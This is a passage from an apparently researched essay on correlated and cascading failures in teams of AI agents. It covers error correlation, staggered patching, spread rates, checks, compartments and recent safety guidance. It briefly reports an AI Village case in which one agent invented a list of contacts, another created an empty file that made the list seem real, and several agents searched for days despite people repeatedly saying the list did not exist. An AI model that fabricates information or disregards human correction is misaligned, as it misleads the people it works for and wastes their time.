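| Team | Failure rates | Correlation | Both fail | At least one fails | Team CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
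| Two copies | 4% and 4% | 0.6 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 14.9 |
| One different, weaker member | 4% and 8% | 0.3 | 1.9% | 10.1% | 13.8 |
| Two improved copies | 3% and 3% | 0.6 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 12.0 |

Halving the correlation reduces joint failures, but improving both copies by a quarter reduces them slightly more and also reduces single failures. The benefit of using different agents is less certain because it depends on an estimated correlation. If the mixed team's true correlation is above about 0.4, its members fail together more often than the original copies did. If one agent fails in only 1% of runs, joint failures occur in at most 1% of runs, whichever partner it has.

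The last row assumes that the correlation stays at 0.6, which is the weak point in the argument for reliability. If the improvement removed only errors that the copies didn't share, they would still fail together in 2.5% of runs. Suppose an outage at a shared provider stops both agents in 1% of runs, and each also fails by itself in 3% of the others. Both then fail in 1.09% of runs. Cutting the separate failures from 3% to 1% only lowers that to 1.01%. Leaving them at 3% but moving one agent to an equally reliable, independent provider lowers it to 0.16%.

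Making members more reliable is better than making them different when it also reduces the errors they share, when a designer can verify the improvement, or when the only available alternative is much weaker. Making them different is better when a second, comparably good member would avoid the cause of the remaining joint failures, as with banks that hold very different portfolios. The team must also be able to use the difference, through a vote, a backup or a test that identifies the right answer. If every member has to succeed, differences can increase the risk of failure. Two agents that each fail in 4% of runs spoil 7.84% of jobs if they fail independently, but only 4% if they always fail together.

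Using a different model may not prevent a shared failure, because some tasks are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of one model that had to reason about their teammates in the card game Hanabi. Accuracy and the difficulty of reading each teammate alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. The excess over this prediction grew with accuracy. Anthropic's small Haiku model did not exceed it, but the stronger Opus 5.5 made joint errors 1.66 times as often as predicted. Better models may therefore share more of their remaining errors, which reduces the benefit of reliability but does not necessarily cancel it.

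For many teams, I expect better members to be the first improvement worth making, especially where one agent's mistakes feed into another's work.

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report cites a study of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The designer should measure reliability on the team's own task, because model rankings can differ from one benchmark to another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no sign of agreement between the rankings, which scored 0.10 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

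### Staggering updates and reactions

In the earlier patching example, installing a new patch everywhere at once carried a 1% chance that all 1,000 organisations would fail together, and waiting carried a 3% risk of a break-in. Suppose 50 organisations install the patch first, and the rest follow a day later if nothing goes wrong. A faulty patch then breaks 50 systems instead of 1,000. If the risk of a break-in is spread evenly over a month, the other 950 face a 0.1% risk during that day. Even if a single attack would hit all of them, a 0.1% chance of 950 failures is much better than a 1% chance of 1,000.

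A day's delay works only if the fault appears within that day and attackers need longer than that. The defect behind Microsoft's November outage went unnoticed for months, so a day's delay would not have exposed it. If attackers can exploit a newly published patch within hours, the risk during the first day might be 1% or more, and the delay would gain almost nothing.

Agents can stagger their reactions too. A server that handles 100 requests a second may answer none if 1,000 agents all retry at the same moment. If each agent waits a random time of up to 20 seconds, about 50 requests arrive each second and the server can cope. This depends on the shared resource recovering between reactions. A server usually does, but a falling market may not, so a fund that waits to sell may get a lower price.

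### Limiting how far a failure spreads

Let R be the average number of other agents that one failing agent causes to fail directly. In a large team with R below 1, each initial error leads to an average of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

failures, including the first. Suppose each agent passes its work to four others, and each of those accepts an error 20% of the time. R is then 0.8, and 100 initial errors lead to 500 failures. Halving the number of initial errors halves the total to 250. A check that stops half of the errors being passed on lowers R to 0.4 and the total to 167. If agents accept errors 30% of the time, R is 1.2 and a single error can spread through most of the team. The same check then matters even more, because it brings R down to 0.6.

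One such check is a form with required fields. In an example from Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without giving the departure airport. If the request is ordinary text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the empty field makes the agent stop and ask.

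Checks also stop good work. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs, a job that passes through 20 of them has an 18% chance of being stopped unnecessarily. A checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may also miss the same errors.

Dividing the team into compartments can also reduce tail risk. Suppose an error starts somewhere among 100 agents in 1% of runs and spreads as far as it can, and the team's loss is the square of the number of failures. In those runs, the loss is 10,000 without compartments and 100 with ten separate groups of ten. However, agents in different groups can't share useful information either.

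Compartments fail if agents remain connected in a way the designer overlooked. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who created the file, and from what source, might have prevented the error, which using models from different companies did not.

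Designers can also save the team's state at intervals and restore the last good version after an error. This brings back files and the agents' memories, but it can't recall an email or get back money that someone has already spent.

### What recent guidance recommends

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, one of which is multi-agent stability. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and study how errors spread, accumulate and coincide through shared components. Organisations that deploy a team should test how its members interact even if each has passed its own safety tests. Developers and deployers share responsibility for testing across deployments that use the same models, tools or infrastructure. The principle covers the right problems but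 doesn't specify how many tests to run or what result counts as a pass.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also note in the *International AI Safety Report* that agents with the same base model or tools may fail together, but that evidence of this in deployed systems "remains limited". They make no specific policy recommendations.

The 2025 guide by Reid and colleagues is the most specific about methods, with four stages and measures for each type of failure. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable and how large a safety factor to use.

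None of this guidance sets a numerical limit on joint failure. A usable limit would have to specify how many agents fail together, over what period and with what probability. For example, it might allow at most a 0.1% chance in any month that more than a tenth of the agents fail within the same hour. A single team would have to run for about 3,000 months, or 250 years, without such an event to demonstrate this directly with 95% confidence. An organisation would therefore have to combine evidence from many similar teams, or estimate the risk from stress tests and the outage records of the components its agents share.
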